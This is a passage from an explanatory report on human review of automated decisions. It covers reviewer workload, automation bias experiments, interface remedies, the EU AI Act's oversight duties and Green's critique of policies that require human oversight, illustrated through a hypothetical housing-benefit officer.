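| Breast scan | Observation | Own judgement before the AI result | Yes | Several images and records, in under three minutes |
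| Bone age | Observation | Same order, in practice | Yes | One X-ray and a textbook |
| Face match | Observation | No solely automated decisions | No | Two pictures; identity only after a stop |
| Denied claim | Journalism and allegations | Review by a doctor, in many states | No | Patient files, reportedly unopened |
| Drafted record | Interviews | Accurate records | Yes | Memory, and any notes or recording |
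| Agent's code | Interviews | None | Partly, from the plan | Code, tests and logs |

Reviewers who formed a view first could compare it with the output, but having a view did not make them use the comparison. It also mattered whether they could learn something new from a second look, as the lung specialists could but the bone-age doctors could not.

The London officers had the worst version of this problem. They could confirm a match only by stopping the person to check their identity, which was the harm the review was supposed to prevent. This may partly explain why they leaned towards stopping people. If a stop was wrong, they would find out within minutes, but a wanted person they let pass would have disappeared into the crowd.

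As in Allegheny County, disagreeing took some reviewers more time or effort than agreeing. A Cigna doctor who doubted a denial would have had to leave the batch and open a file, and a breast specialist who took a mark seriously had less time for the next patient. Dana's city could copy the better features of these settings by redesigning her screen. It could show the payslips beside the application and hide the score until she had entered her own view, but she would have no more time to read the payslips.

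## What does workload do to review?

Dana is short of time, and some of the best measurements of how time pressure affects review come from a patent office. Reviewers there check inventors' applications rather than software outputs, but they face the same choice between reading further and moving on.

### Less time, more approvals

A patent examiner searches for earlier inventions that resemble the one in the application, then grants or rejects the application. At the US Patent and Trademark Office, each promotion cuts the hours an examiner may spend on an application by 10 to 15%, and examiners at the top grade have about half as long as those at the bottom. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed individual examiners through successive promotions. As their time shrank, examiners scrutinised applications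 less and granted more of them. The extra patents were of below-average quality.

Because the comparison follows the same examiners over time, the effect can't be explained by careless examiners ending up with less time. Promotion also brings experience, which might lead examiners to grant more patents for good reasons, but the low quality of the extra patents makes this explanation less likely.

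Frakes and Wasserman note that examiners spend 19 hours on an average application. A reviewer can therefore be short of time even with an allowance that looks generous. Time pressure also skews errors toward granting applications. The office presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to reject it will tend to grant it. In Dana's office, the software's recommendation likewise stands unless she finds a reason to override it. If her seven minutes end before she finds the misread payslip, the applicant remains rejected.

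### Efficiency and thoroughness

Hollnagel describes the general pattern in *The ETTO Principle* (2009), whose title stands for "efficiency-thoroughness trade-off". People seldom have the time and resources to finish their work as thoroughly as they would like, so they trade thoroughness against efficiency, usually without deciding to. They do this by using rules of thumb such as "it looks fine", "it is normally all right" and "someone else will check it later".

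These rules mostly work. If the software is right 97 times in 100, a reviewer who assumes each case is fine will be right just as often. Hollnagel concludes that the same shortcuts produce both good and bad outcomes, much as Dekker does about departures from procedure. The rule that someone else will catch mistakes is riskier in an office with several layers of review. Dana may count on the appeals team to catch hers, while the appeals team assumes that she read the file.

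The principle is more useful for describing reviews than for predicting them. It explains a hurried review and a slow one equally well after the fact, but it doesn't estimate how many more errors a reviewer misses for each minute lost.

### When disagreeing costs more than agreeing

In Allegheny County, hotline staff who departed from a mandatory label had to explain why in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Suppose an override in Dana's office takes fifteen extra minutes for a form and a signature, which is the time she has for two other applicants. She will probably still override when the software is plainly wrong, but she may let a recommendation stand when she only has a doubt, even though doubtful cases are often the ones that most need a closer look.

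Written reasons make the reviewer think, let a supervisor spot bad overrides, and show the software company where its product fails. The city could remove the imbalance by also requiring a reason each time Dana approves a recommendation, but at a minute each, that would take an hour of her day. Requiring reasons for a random tenth of approvals, without telling her in advance which ones, would take about six minutes.

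A much-cited example of unequal effort comes from the British Home Office. Its Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool applies rules to immigration records and recommends which case an official should take up next, and for what action. The official accepts or rejects each recommendation. In November 2024 The Guardian reported that officials had to explain a rejection in writing but could accept a recommendation without giving a reason. Its source was training manuals that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained.

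In a dispute over how much of the manuals it had to publish, the Home Office told the data protection regulator that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections (ICO, *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice*, 2024). It added that accepting a recommendation does not itself trigger the action, because the official must still enter it in the main casework system.

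None of this contradicts the report about written reasons, but accepting takes work too, and rejecting may even be quicker if a few words are enough to explain it. Still, a written reason gives someone else something to question, which the routine entry of an action does not. The regulator accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC, but it was ruling on whether the department could withhold information, not on whether officials reviewed cases properly.

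IPIC also lists cases in order of priority. Officials can reject a bad recommendation near the top, but even with equal paperwork they may never see a case that the tool wrongly placed near the bottom. The Home Office says it checks a random sample of data from its rules each year, which might catch some of these errors.

In August 2025 Privacy International (2025) complained to the regulator that migrants appear to be subject to automated decisions without adequate human review. Its press release says that migrants are not adequately informed and so cannot challenge how the Home Office processes their data. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) also covers a second tool, for reviewing electronic monitoring. The complaint is one side's case, and requiring more paperwork to reject a recommendation than to accept one does not by itself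 prove that any official accepted a recommendation they would otherwise have rejected. The Home Office could test this fairly cheaply by no longer requiring the written reason in some teams and comparing their rejection rates with those of other teams.

### Speed targets and monotony

The Home Office has no target for acceptances, but officials may still have a target for speed, which can also push them to agree with the score. An officer who spends twenty minutes reading each file finishes 21 cases in a seven-hour day, while one who goes by the score can finish sixty. The second officer looks almost three times as productive in the manager's weekly figures, which don't include wrongful rejections.

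Even a reviewer with enough time may stop noticing errors when they are rare. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer moving around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Within about half an hour, they began to miss more of them. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested the effect of rarity in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Dana's work is more varied than watching a dial, so the size of the effect may be different. But if rarity has any such effect on reviewers, a city that buys more accurate software should expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

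### Designing a job that people can do

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to try overseeing an AI model that marked student answers, and then to redesign the job. Four groups of three received printed answers with the model's marks. They had twenty minutes to check 82 answers, or less than fifteen seconds each. The researchers told them that university rules required a human to oversee the marking.

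Participants often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about making sure that borderline students got a fair result or, once they understood the AI's strengths and weaknesses, looking for marks it had awarded wrongly. Some concentrated on tests that were easy and pleasant to mark. That may keep reviewers motivated, but it is a poor way to find errors unless those are the tests the AI gets wrong.

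In the discussions, participants wanted a clear explanation of their responsibilities and some insight into how the AI reached its marks. They also wanted to contribute meaningfully to the result and to have contact with colleagues. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with SMART, a theory of work design under which good work is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery, leaves them some autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. From this they derived twelve considerations for designers of oversight software.

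The workshops were short, and the participants' paper designs cannot show whether a more satisfying job leads to more corrected errors. Such a job may well help, since a bored or exhausted reviewer is unlikely to look closely. Software designers can influence four of the five parts of SMART, for instance by varying the cases or by telling Dana later whether her overrides were right. They have much less influence over the fifth, demands, because the city decides how many cases she gets.

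### One reviewer and 240 cases

An example in which every figure is assumed shows how much depends on that number. A reviewer has 480 minutes a day to review 240 cases. The software is wrong in 3% of them, so it makes 7.2 errors a day. A two-minute glance at a case catches 20% of errors, and a proper twelve-minute check catches 80%. If she picks 40 cases that look likely to be wrong, 12% of them will contain errors.

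| Approach | Reviewers | Errors caught per day | Errors missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glance at all 240 cases | 1 | 1.44 | 5.76 |
| Check 40 random cases properly | 1 | 0.96 | 6.24 |
| Check 40 well-chosen cases properly | 1 | 3.84 | 3.36 |
| Check all 240 cases properly | 6 | 5.76 | 1.44 |

Glancing at every case catches more errors than checking forty random cases properly, so thorough review is not always better. A glance finds a fifth of the errors in a sixth of the time a proper check takes. This holds only if enough errors are visible at a glance. If glances found less than about 13% of errors, the random checks would catch more. A glance at Dana's screen, for example, would not reveal a misread payslip, because the payslip is only in the file.

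Choosing the cases well quadruples the number of errors caught in the same day's work. The choice doesn't have to be perfect, because reviewing the forty cases catches more errors than glancing does as long as more than 4.5% of those cases are wrong, one and a half times the ordinary rate. But a bad rule for choosing, such as Dana's range of 40 to 60, can catch fewer errors than choosing at random.

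She could guard against this by picking five of her forty cases at random from the rest. She would catch about 0.4 fewer errors a day, but she might eventually discover a kind of error that her rule overlooks. She would expect to find only about one such error in a month of twenty working days.

The first reviewer, working on the well-chosen cases, catches 3.84 errors a day. The other 200 cases contain 2.4 errors, and the five extra reviewers needed to check them would together catch only 1.92, or 0.384 each. If a reviewer costs 200 euros a day, the first costs about 52 euros per error caught and each of the others about 520. A finance director will notice the difference, but the higher cost may still be worth paying when the error is a family wrongly refused housing support.

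The example leaves out reviewers' own mistakes. If a reviewer who checks a case properly also reverses 1% of the correct outputs, six reviewers checking everything would create 2.3 new errors a day, leaving a net reduction of 3.43 errors. One reviewer checking forty well-chosen cases would achieve a net reduction of 3.49, so the other five would add no net benefit.

### When volume doubles

If 480 cases arrive instead of 240, they contain 14.4 errors. A reviewer who checks forty well-chosen cases still catches 3.84, so the number she misses more than triples, from 3.36 to 10.56. A reviewer who glances at every case now has only one minute for each. If that halves her detection rate, she catches the same 1.44 errors as before and misses almost 13, though she would log twice as many reviews.

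*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) analyses what happens when the volume of items keeps growing. It compares the time needed to review every item properly with the time reviewers have. In its worked example, the office needs 2,880 minutes and has 480. When the load stays above capacity, reviewers have to skip items or read them less carefully.

The main result is about growth. If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually wins, however much spare capacity the office had at first. Where capacity stays constant, the time left is

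ln(*s*) / ln(1 + *g*),

where *s* is capacity divided by the present load and *g* is the load's yearly growth rate. An office with twice the capacity it needs and a load growing by 30% a year has 2.6 years left. Doubling the staff gives it only another 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% would nearly double the time to five years. Naito therefore prefers limits on what enters review, such as a maximum number of submissions per person, to hiring alone.

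Naito collects figures on the growth in submissions. Researchers who adopted language models posted between 23.7% and 89.3% more preprints, depending on field and background. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, an increase the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting. There are also signs that reviewers are coping by handing the work to AI. By one estimate, 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI.

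These figures show submissions rising in particular fields, and a jump in one month is not a yearly growth rate. Naito's simulation draws its growth rates from assumed ranges. In the median run, an institution that relied only on more and better reviewers ran out of capacity in year 5, and one that also limited submissions and discouraged long ones ran out in year 8. Most of this advantage disappears if applicants learn how to get around the measures against long submissions within about six years. The assumption that hiring cannot keep pace is also somewhat doubtful where applicants pay fees, because an office with twice the applications has more money for examiners, although it still has to train them.

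Naito limits the argument to institutions that anyone can flood with material, and excludes hospitals where a fixed medical staff uses AI on its own patients. Dana's office falls between the two. Anyone can apply for housing support, but a household has little reason to apply fifty times, and the software produces one recommendation per application. Her workload is more likely to double because the city removes a colleague, since halving the number of reviewers increases each one's caseload as much as doubling the applications would.

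Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe an industry panel on generative AI in New Zealand and quote a senior manager at a multinational who wanted to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within eighteen months. They write that a colleague can now generate a plausible fifty-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours correcting. Reviewers sometimes "let it go" because they cannot keep up. Tate and Yang report burnout and high turnover among experts, and warn that the junior staff who replace them may trust AI more and sign off faster.

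They say that reviewers used to do about 20% of the work on a document and now do more than 80%, but they cite no measurements. A larger share does not by itself show that reviewers are busier. If a report once took eight hours to write and two to review, and now takes half an hour to generate and two hours to review, the reviewer's share has risen from 20% to 80%, but the reviewing time hasn't changed. Reviewers become busier when colleagues use the time saved on writing to produce more reports.

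An overloaded office can also let cases wait. Naito proposes a fixed limit on reviewers' hours, with unfinished cases carried over to the next period, so that the overload shows up as a queue. This is more honest than two-minute reviews. A patent applicant can probably tolerate the delay, but for someone about to lose a flat, a late approval may be no better than a wrongful rejection.

### When the saving survives

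Cities buy such software partly to save staff time, so it matters whether proper review uses up the saving. Let *m* be the minutes an officer needs to decide a case without the software, *r* the minutes for a proper check, *q* the share of cases that get one, and *c* the average minutes per case spent correcting errors. The office saves staff time as long as

*q* × *r* + *c* < *m*.

Suppose the 240 cases would take twenty minutes each without software, which is work for ten officers. With software and a proper twelve-minute check of every case, the office needs six reviewers, plus about a quarter of a post to redo the cases they find wrong. This saves almost four posts, less the price of the software. With one reviewer checking only well-chosen cases, it saves almost nine. The office can review every case properly and still save staff time here because checking a case is faster than deciding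 it.

The gap is much smaller in Dana's office, where she needs twenty minutes to read a file when she checks the software and about as long when she decides by herself. The city therefore saves almost nothing on the cases she reviews properly, and its savings come from the files she doesn't open. Proper review is more likely to leave some savings where someone can check a result much faster than produce it, as a social worker probably can with drafted notes of a recent conversation.

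Leaving files closed is not necessarily worse for applicants as a group, because officers without software make mistakes too. If they got 1% of the 240 cases wrong, they would make 2.4 wrong decisions a day. On the assumptions of the worked example, and ignoring the reviewers' own false corrections, the office could match that error rate with three and a half reviewers who start with the cases most likely to be wrong, which would save about six posts.

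But 100 applicants a day would get a decision that no human had looked at, and those decisions would count as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. The city would need a legal ground for them and would have to provide safeguards. Checking them properly instead would take another two and a half reviewers, who would together catch about one error a day.

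## How strong is automation bias, and what reduces it?

With more time per case, Dana could open the file, but she might still read it with the score of 82 in mind. Psychologists have measured this kind of influence since the 1990s. In some experiments, people hardly ever followed wrong advice, while in others, experienced radiologists followed it about half the time. Much of the variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

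Automation bias produces two kinds of error. If Dana rejects an eligible applicant because the software recommended rejection, she makes what psychologists call an error of commission. If she approves someone with an undeclared income because the software didn't flag it, she makes an error of omission. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students did a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event that the instruments showed, students with the aid missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had only the instruments. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

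Most later trials have measured only errors of commission, which are easier to stage. This is unfortunate because most proposed remedies work by making people doubt an output, and in an error of omission there is no output to doubt.

### Attention and rare errors

Researchers once studied complacency (pilots or plant operators monitoring their automation too little) separately from automation bias (people following bad advice from automation). Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both literatures in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and argued that the two problems overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention. Someone who has found the automation reliable shifts attention from it to the tasks they must do themselves. Both experts and novices do this.

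Automation bias seems to be worse when the automation performs steadily. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers in a flight simulator noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low.

Some safety researchers think "complacency" is often the wrong diagnosis, because a person deciding under uncertainty may have good reasons to rely on an aid. For example, people may miss errors because errors are rare. Volunteers who searched cluttered pictures for tools missed a much larger share of the tools when few pictures contained one, partly because people stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything. People also want stronger evidence before they report something unusual, and signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgements, shows how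 much difference that can make.

Suppose each case gives Dana an impression of how wrong the output looks. On her scale, correct outputs average 0 and wrong ones average *d*, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. She overrides when the impression passes a threshold. If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, and a missed error is exactly as bad as a wrongful override, she makes the fewest mistakes by setting the threshold at

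*d*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d*.

The rarer the errors, the higher the threshold. The table assumes that *d* is 2, so wrong outputs stand out fairly clearly.

| Software's error rate | Errors per 1,000 cases | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 46 | 54 | 16 |
| 3% | 30 | 7 | 23 | 3 |
| 1% | 10 | 1 | 9 | Fewer than 1 |

When the software's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, Dana's detection rate falls from 46% to 10%. Applicants are still much better off, since 9 errors per thousand cases get through instead of 54, but her review now corrects only one. Her threshold keeps the total number of mistakes as low as possible, so she isn't lazy, or biased in the ordinary sense. The city could reasonably weigh the two kinds of mistake differently. If it considers a missed error ten times as bad as a wrongful override, she should lower her threshold.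 With the 1% software, she would then catch about four of the ten errors and wrongly override about 16 correct outputs.

The table probably overstates how well she does with the better software, because it keeps *d* fixed. Developers tend to fix obvious errors first, so the remaining errors will look more like correct outputs.

### A heart-sound AI that stopped working

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Six of the 48 said without being asked that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

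The physicians overrode some of the AI's answers. Accepting every answer would have scored 90% at the start and 0% at the end. They scored lower than that at first because they overrode correct answers, and far higher at the end because they rejected many wrong ones. Yet most never concluded that the AI had broken down. Similarly, hotline staff in Allegheny County corrected wrong scores one family at a time but for over two years missed the fault that caused them.

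We don't know how the physicians would have scored alone, so it is hard to say how much of the fall in accuracy the AI caused. In the last block, the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues, which might have confused anyone. According to Neely, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed much more abruptly than most real systems do. A gradual decline would presumably be even harder to notice. The researchers call their results initial evidence and suggest that organisations watch for patterns across thousands of decisions. In Dana's office, that is a job for her manager, who has the weekly figures.

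### Other professionals, and very different numbers

An earlier study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes it as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists got 80% of the ratings right when the suggestion was right, and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

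Those drops overstate the harm because they compare accuracy after wrong suggestions with accuracy after correct ones, and the correct ones may have raised accuracy. A fairer comparison is with the same radiologist working alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that made this kind of comparison. It reports that wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below the level without AI, and that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. The tenfold figure must refer to odds unless accuracy without AI was 10% or lower, since a probability cannot exceed 100%.

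At the other extreme, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with members of the public. Participants made an identification, then saw a recommendation that sometimes contradicted it. The public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. Psychologists call the tendency to discount a machine's advice algorithm aversion, and it can also occur in offices.

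Evidence on public officials comes from a series of Dutch experiments. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers reported no automation bias. In the second experiment, however, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers call this selective adherence. A repeat of the experiment with more than 1,300 civil servants found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. By then it was widely known that the Dutch authorities had wrongly pursued thousands of families over childcare benefits with the help of a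 discriminatory algorithm, and this scandal may have made officials more cautious.

The Dutch researchers tested whether people trust algorithms more than they trust experts. Someone who relies equally, and too heavily, on both would not count as biased in this test, but Dana's applicants would still be harmed.

Incentives may explain some of the remaining differences. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in questions such as whether a defendant would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that matched their work, and where such experts did show bias, it was much weaker. The mammogram study is an exception, since its participants were radiologists rating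 mammograms, although no patient depended on their answers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and were less likely to correct a mistake if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. This suggests that reviewers who must fill in a form for each override will let some doubtful outputs stand.

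### Warnings and training

Telling reviewers about automation bias is the cheapest remedy, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the studies available in 2010 that training and instructions do not prevent it. Their account of attention would predict this, because a person who knows about the bias still has to decide, case by case, where to look.

Practice with failures reduces automation bias more than a lecture does. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a diagnostic aid. Those who saw occasional wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely. The experiment was small, but a city could copy the idea by adding misread payslips from previous months to Dana's training.

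General education about AI offers less protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had taken a course in using AI. Those whose chatbot gave some wrong recommendations scored about 14 percentage points lower than those whose chatbot gave none. As with the mammograms, part of that difference arose because correct advice helped the second group. Still, the trained physicians did not catch every error, even though they were free to ignore the chatbot.

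### Explanations

An explanation can help a reviewer see where the AI went wrong, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper mainly about language models that audit software for security flaws, also summarises the research on people. It reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem from scratch.

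The form of the explanation also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each gave free-text diagnoses for 20 real cases, based on a short description and at least one scan. Step-by-step reasoning from the model improved their accuracy most, according to HealthManagement's summary, *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. A radiologist can check each step of the reasoning against the scan, while a list mostly adds plausible alternatives.

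Dana would learn almost nothing from a screen that showed only "main factor: income". If it showed "monthly income of 4,200 euros, from the March payslip", she would know where to look, and could open that payslip and find the misreading in under a minute. But this explanation wouldn't help her find an undeclared income that the software had missed.

### Showing the software's doubts

Software can also show users how far to trust it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors inserted deliberately. Some physicians also saw a reminder of the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number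 and a red, amber or green light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is one of the more encouraging results, although the interval is wide and the trial cannot separate the effect of the reminder from that of the lights. The researchers averaged ratings from three language models from different families instead of using ChatGPT's own, so the physicians in effect got a second opinion. A city could do the same, but if all the models misread a smudged payslip, a green light would make Dana less likely to open the file.

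In a stricter version, called selective prediction, the software hides its output when its confidence is low, and the reviewer decides alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), which surveyed hospital clinicians, reports less harm overall but more false negatives, where a clinician misses a condition that the patient has. The clinicians may have taken the missing output as a sign that nothing was wrong. If so, a feature meant to prevent errors of commission can also cause errors of omission.

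### Judging before seeing the output

Reviewers can also commit to an answer before they see the software's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think about the case. *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance. In the best-known experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) asked 199 online volunteers to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation right away, but they also liked these designs least.

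In the heart-sound trial, physicians who formed their own view first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer first. They scored lower in the last block, where the AI was always wrong (52% against 65%).

One possible reason is that the studies measured different things. People can follow wrong advice less often without being right more often, because they may also reject more correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, the cadets and members of the public committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and then rejected a good deal of correct advice. Over a whole trial, the two effects could cancel out. But this can't explain the last block of the heart-sound trial, in which the physicians received no correct advice.

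In that study, the quality of the first answer may have mattered more. Suppose a physician must choose between "normal" and "abnormal" and the AI is always wrong. If her first answer is wrong, the AI's answer matches it and she has no reason to listen again. If her first answer is right, the AI's answer contradicts it and she may switch to the wrong one. Judging first therefore leaves her about as accurate as she would be without the AI, or somewhat less. A physician who sees the AI's answer first has a specific claim to test as she listens, and an obvious mismatch may make her more cautious. This explanation would fit the results, but nobody has tested it. The mismatched cues may also have made the first judgements less accurate, and with only 48 physicians split between two groups, chance could explain some of the gap.

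The trial is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because its AI was always wrong and no hospital would keep using such a tool. It is better evidence that judging first depends on reviewers who can judge the case well without help. Dana can read a payslip more reliably than most physicians can classify a faint murmur, so hiding the score from her at first is still worth trying if she has time to read the payslip. The radiologists who assessed bone age also judged first, and they mostly kept their original answer regardless of the tool's.

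### The duty to enable awareness

The EU AI Act mentions automation bias in only one requirement, Article 14's rule that reviewers be able to remain aware of it. As far as Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier know, the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), they find little in the legislative history to explain why it does. The European Parliament had cited experiments and called for safe design and suitable training, but the final recitals leave this out. The Act also doesn't explain why it names automation bias rather than, say, algorithm aversion.

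The duty falls on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions. But automation bias also depends on workload, training and whether anyone holds reviewers to account, all of which the deployer controls. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read the duty into Article 26 as well, which requires deployers to give reviewers the necessary competence, training and support. They argue that this should include making reviewers aware of automation bias, as far as the deployer controls its causes. They call this reading plausible but do not claim that the text compels it.

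They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as only a duty to notify users. On that reading, a line on Dana's login page about the dangers of over-reliance would be enough, though research on warnings suggests it would change very little. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a provider has to find out whether its measures work. But a provider that worried only about automation bias might design screens that encourage doubt about every output, and the resulting wrongful overrides would harm the city and its applicants.

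Breaches can bring substantial fines, but a regulator would have trouble proving one because awareness is a state of mind. Even if the regulator looks for biased decisions instead, one wrong decision is weak evidence, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the software. Psychologists establish a bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, but Laux and Ruschemeier think re-enacting an office's work this way would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses who examine what reviewers were told, how the work was organised and, from the logs, how quickly reviewers decided.

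The expert would also need to know which decisions were wrong, and people may disagree about that. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring. A provider treats its software as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's test, but with so few applicants a reviewer might reasonably see no unfairness. EU discrimination law does not require her to use the provider's formula. If she accepts the list, nobody can say she was biased towards the software until they settle whether the list was fair.

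Another gap is that some systems are exempt from the duty altogether. Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that a system for a sensitive use is not high-risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper review. Because of automation bias, such a system may influence that assessment anyway. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers should consider the safeguard against automation bias before they claim the exception. They also argue that meeting the Act's duties does not exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. In its SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender's choice depends decisively on it. The score would still count as an automated decision even if a reviewer were aware of her own bias.

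Laux and Ruschemeier's main proposal concerns the technical standards, which standards bodies were still drafting at the time. They argue that a standard on human oversight should refer to the "state of research" on how people work with AI, covering all the relevant biases, and should ideally bind deployers as well as providers. Both would then have to keep up with the evidence. Testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias would be the most rigorous way to comply, but Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that legislators or standards bodies will demand anything so expensive for every high-risk system. A checklist of causes and remedies, verified by psychologists, would be cheaper.

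A checklist written in 2025 would probably have recommended, without much qualification, that reviewers judge a case before seeing the score. The heart-sound trial would now be a reason to revise that advice. Tying the standard to current research would allow the revision, but a provider could then cite the trial to justify showing the score first, or the ingredients experiment to justify hiding it. While the findings conflict, a regulator would learn more from testing the provider's own screen with reviewers like Dana and files like hers.

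## Does required human review do more good than harm?

If tests showed that Dana missed most of the software's errors, the city could give her more time or a better screen. A legislator might instead ask whether the law should require her review at all. Bad review costs money and may also do harm, because people who believe an officer checks every case may accept software they would otherwise refuse.

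### Green's argument

Green (2022) makes the best-known version of this objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 passed or proposed laws, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents concerning American risk scores used in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress human discretion, including a Canadian directive that requires a person to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases. Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", as a Washington State law on facial recognition does. Green found the documents through searches, academic papers and news stories, so the counts don't show how common each type is worldwide.

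The argument can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments allow themselves to use risky software on condition that a person oversees it.
2. People cannot reliably do the overseeing that these policies require.
3. The requirement still reassures courts and the public, and it gives agencies and vendors someone else to blame.
4. Such policies therefore help faulty systems into use without protecting people from them.

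Green defends the second premise for each type of policy. An agency can avoid a rule about "solely" automated decisions by adding a token human signature. Giving reviewers discretion can make decisions worse, since American judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. "Meaningful" review is supposed to mean that reviewers can disagree with the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. But judges can already disagree, explanations sometimes make people trust wrong outputs more, and automation bias persists even after training.

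Green's main example for the third premise is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it can't change a sentence, and that if it can, the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough to be used that way.

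In a second example, police in Detroit wrongfully arrested someone after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who cited "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the detective, because they chose to use the system.

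Green adds that even perfect reviewers could not justify a system that is unjust when it works, and gives police facial recognition as an example. Studies of how well reviewers perform therefore could not settle this point.

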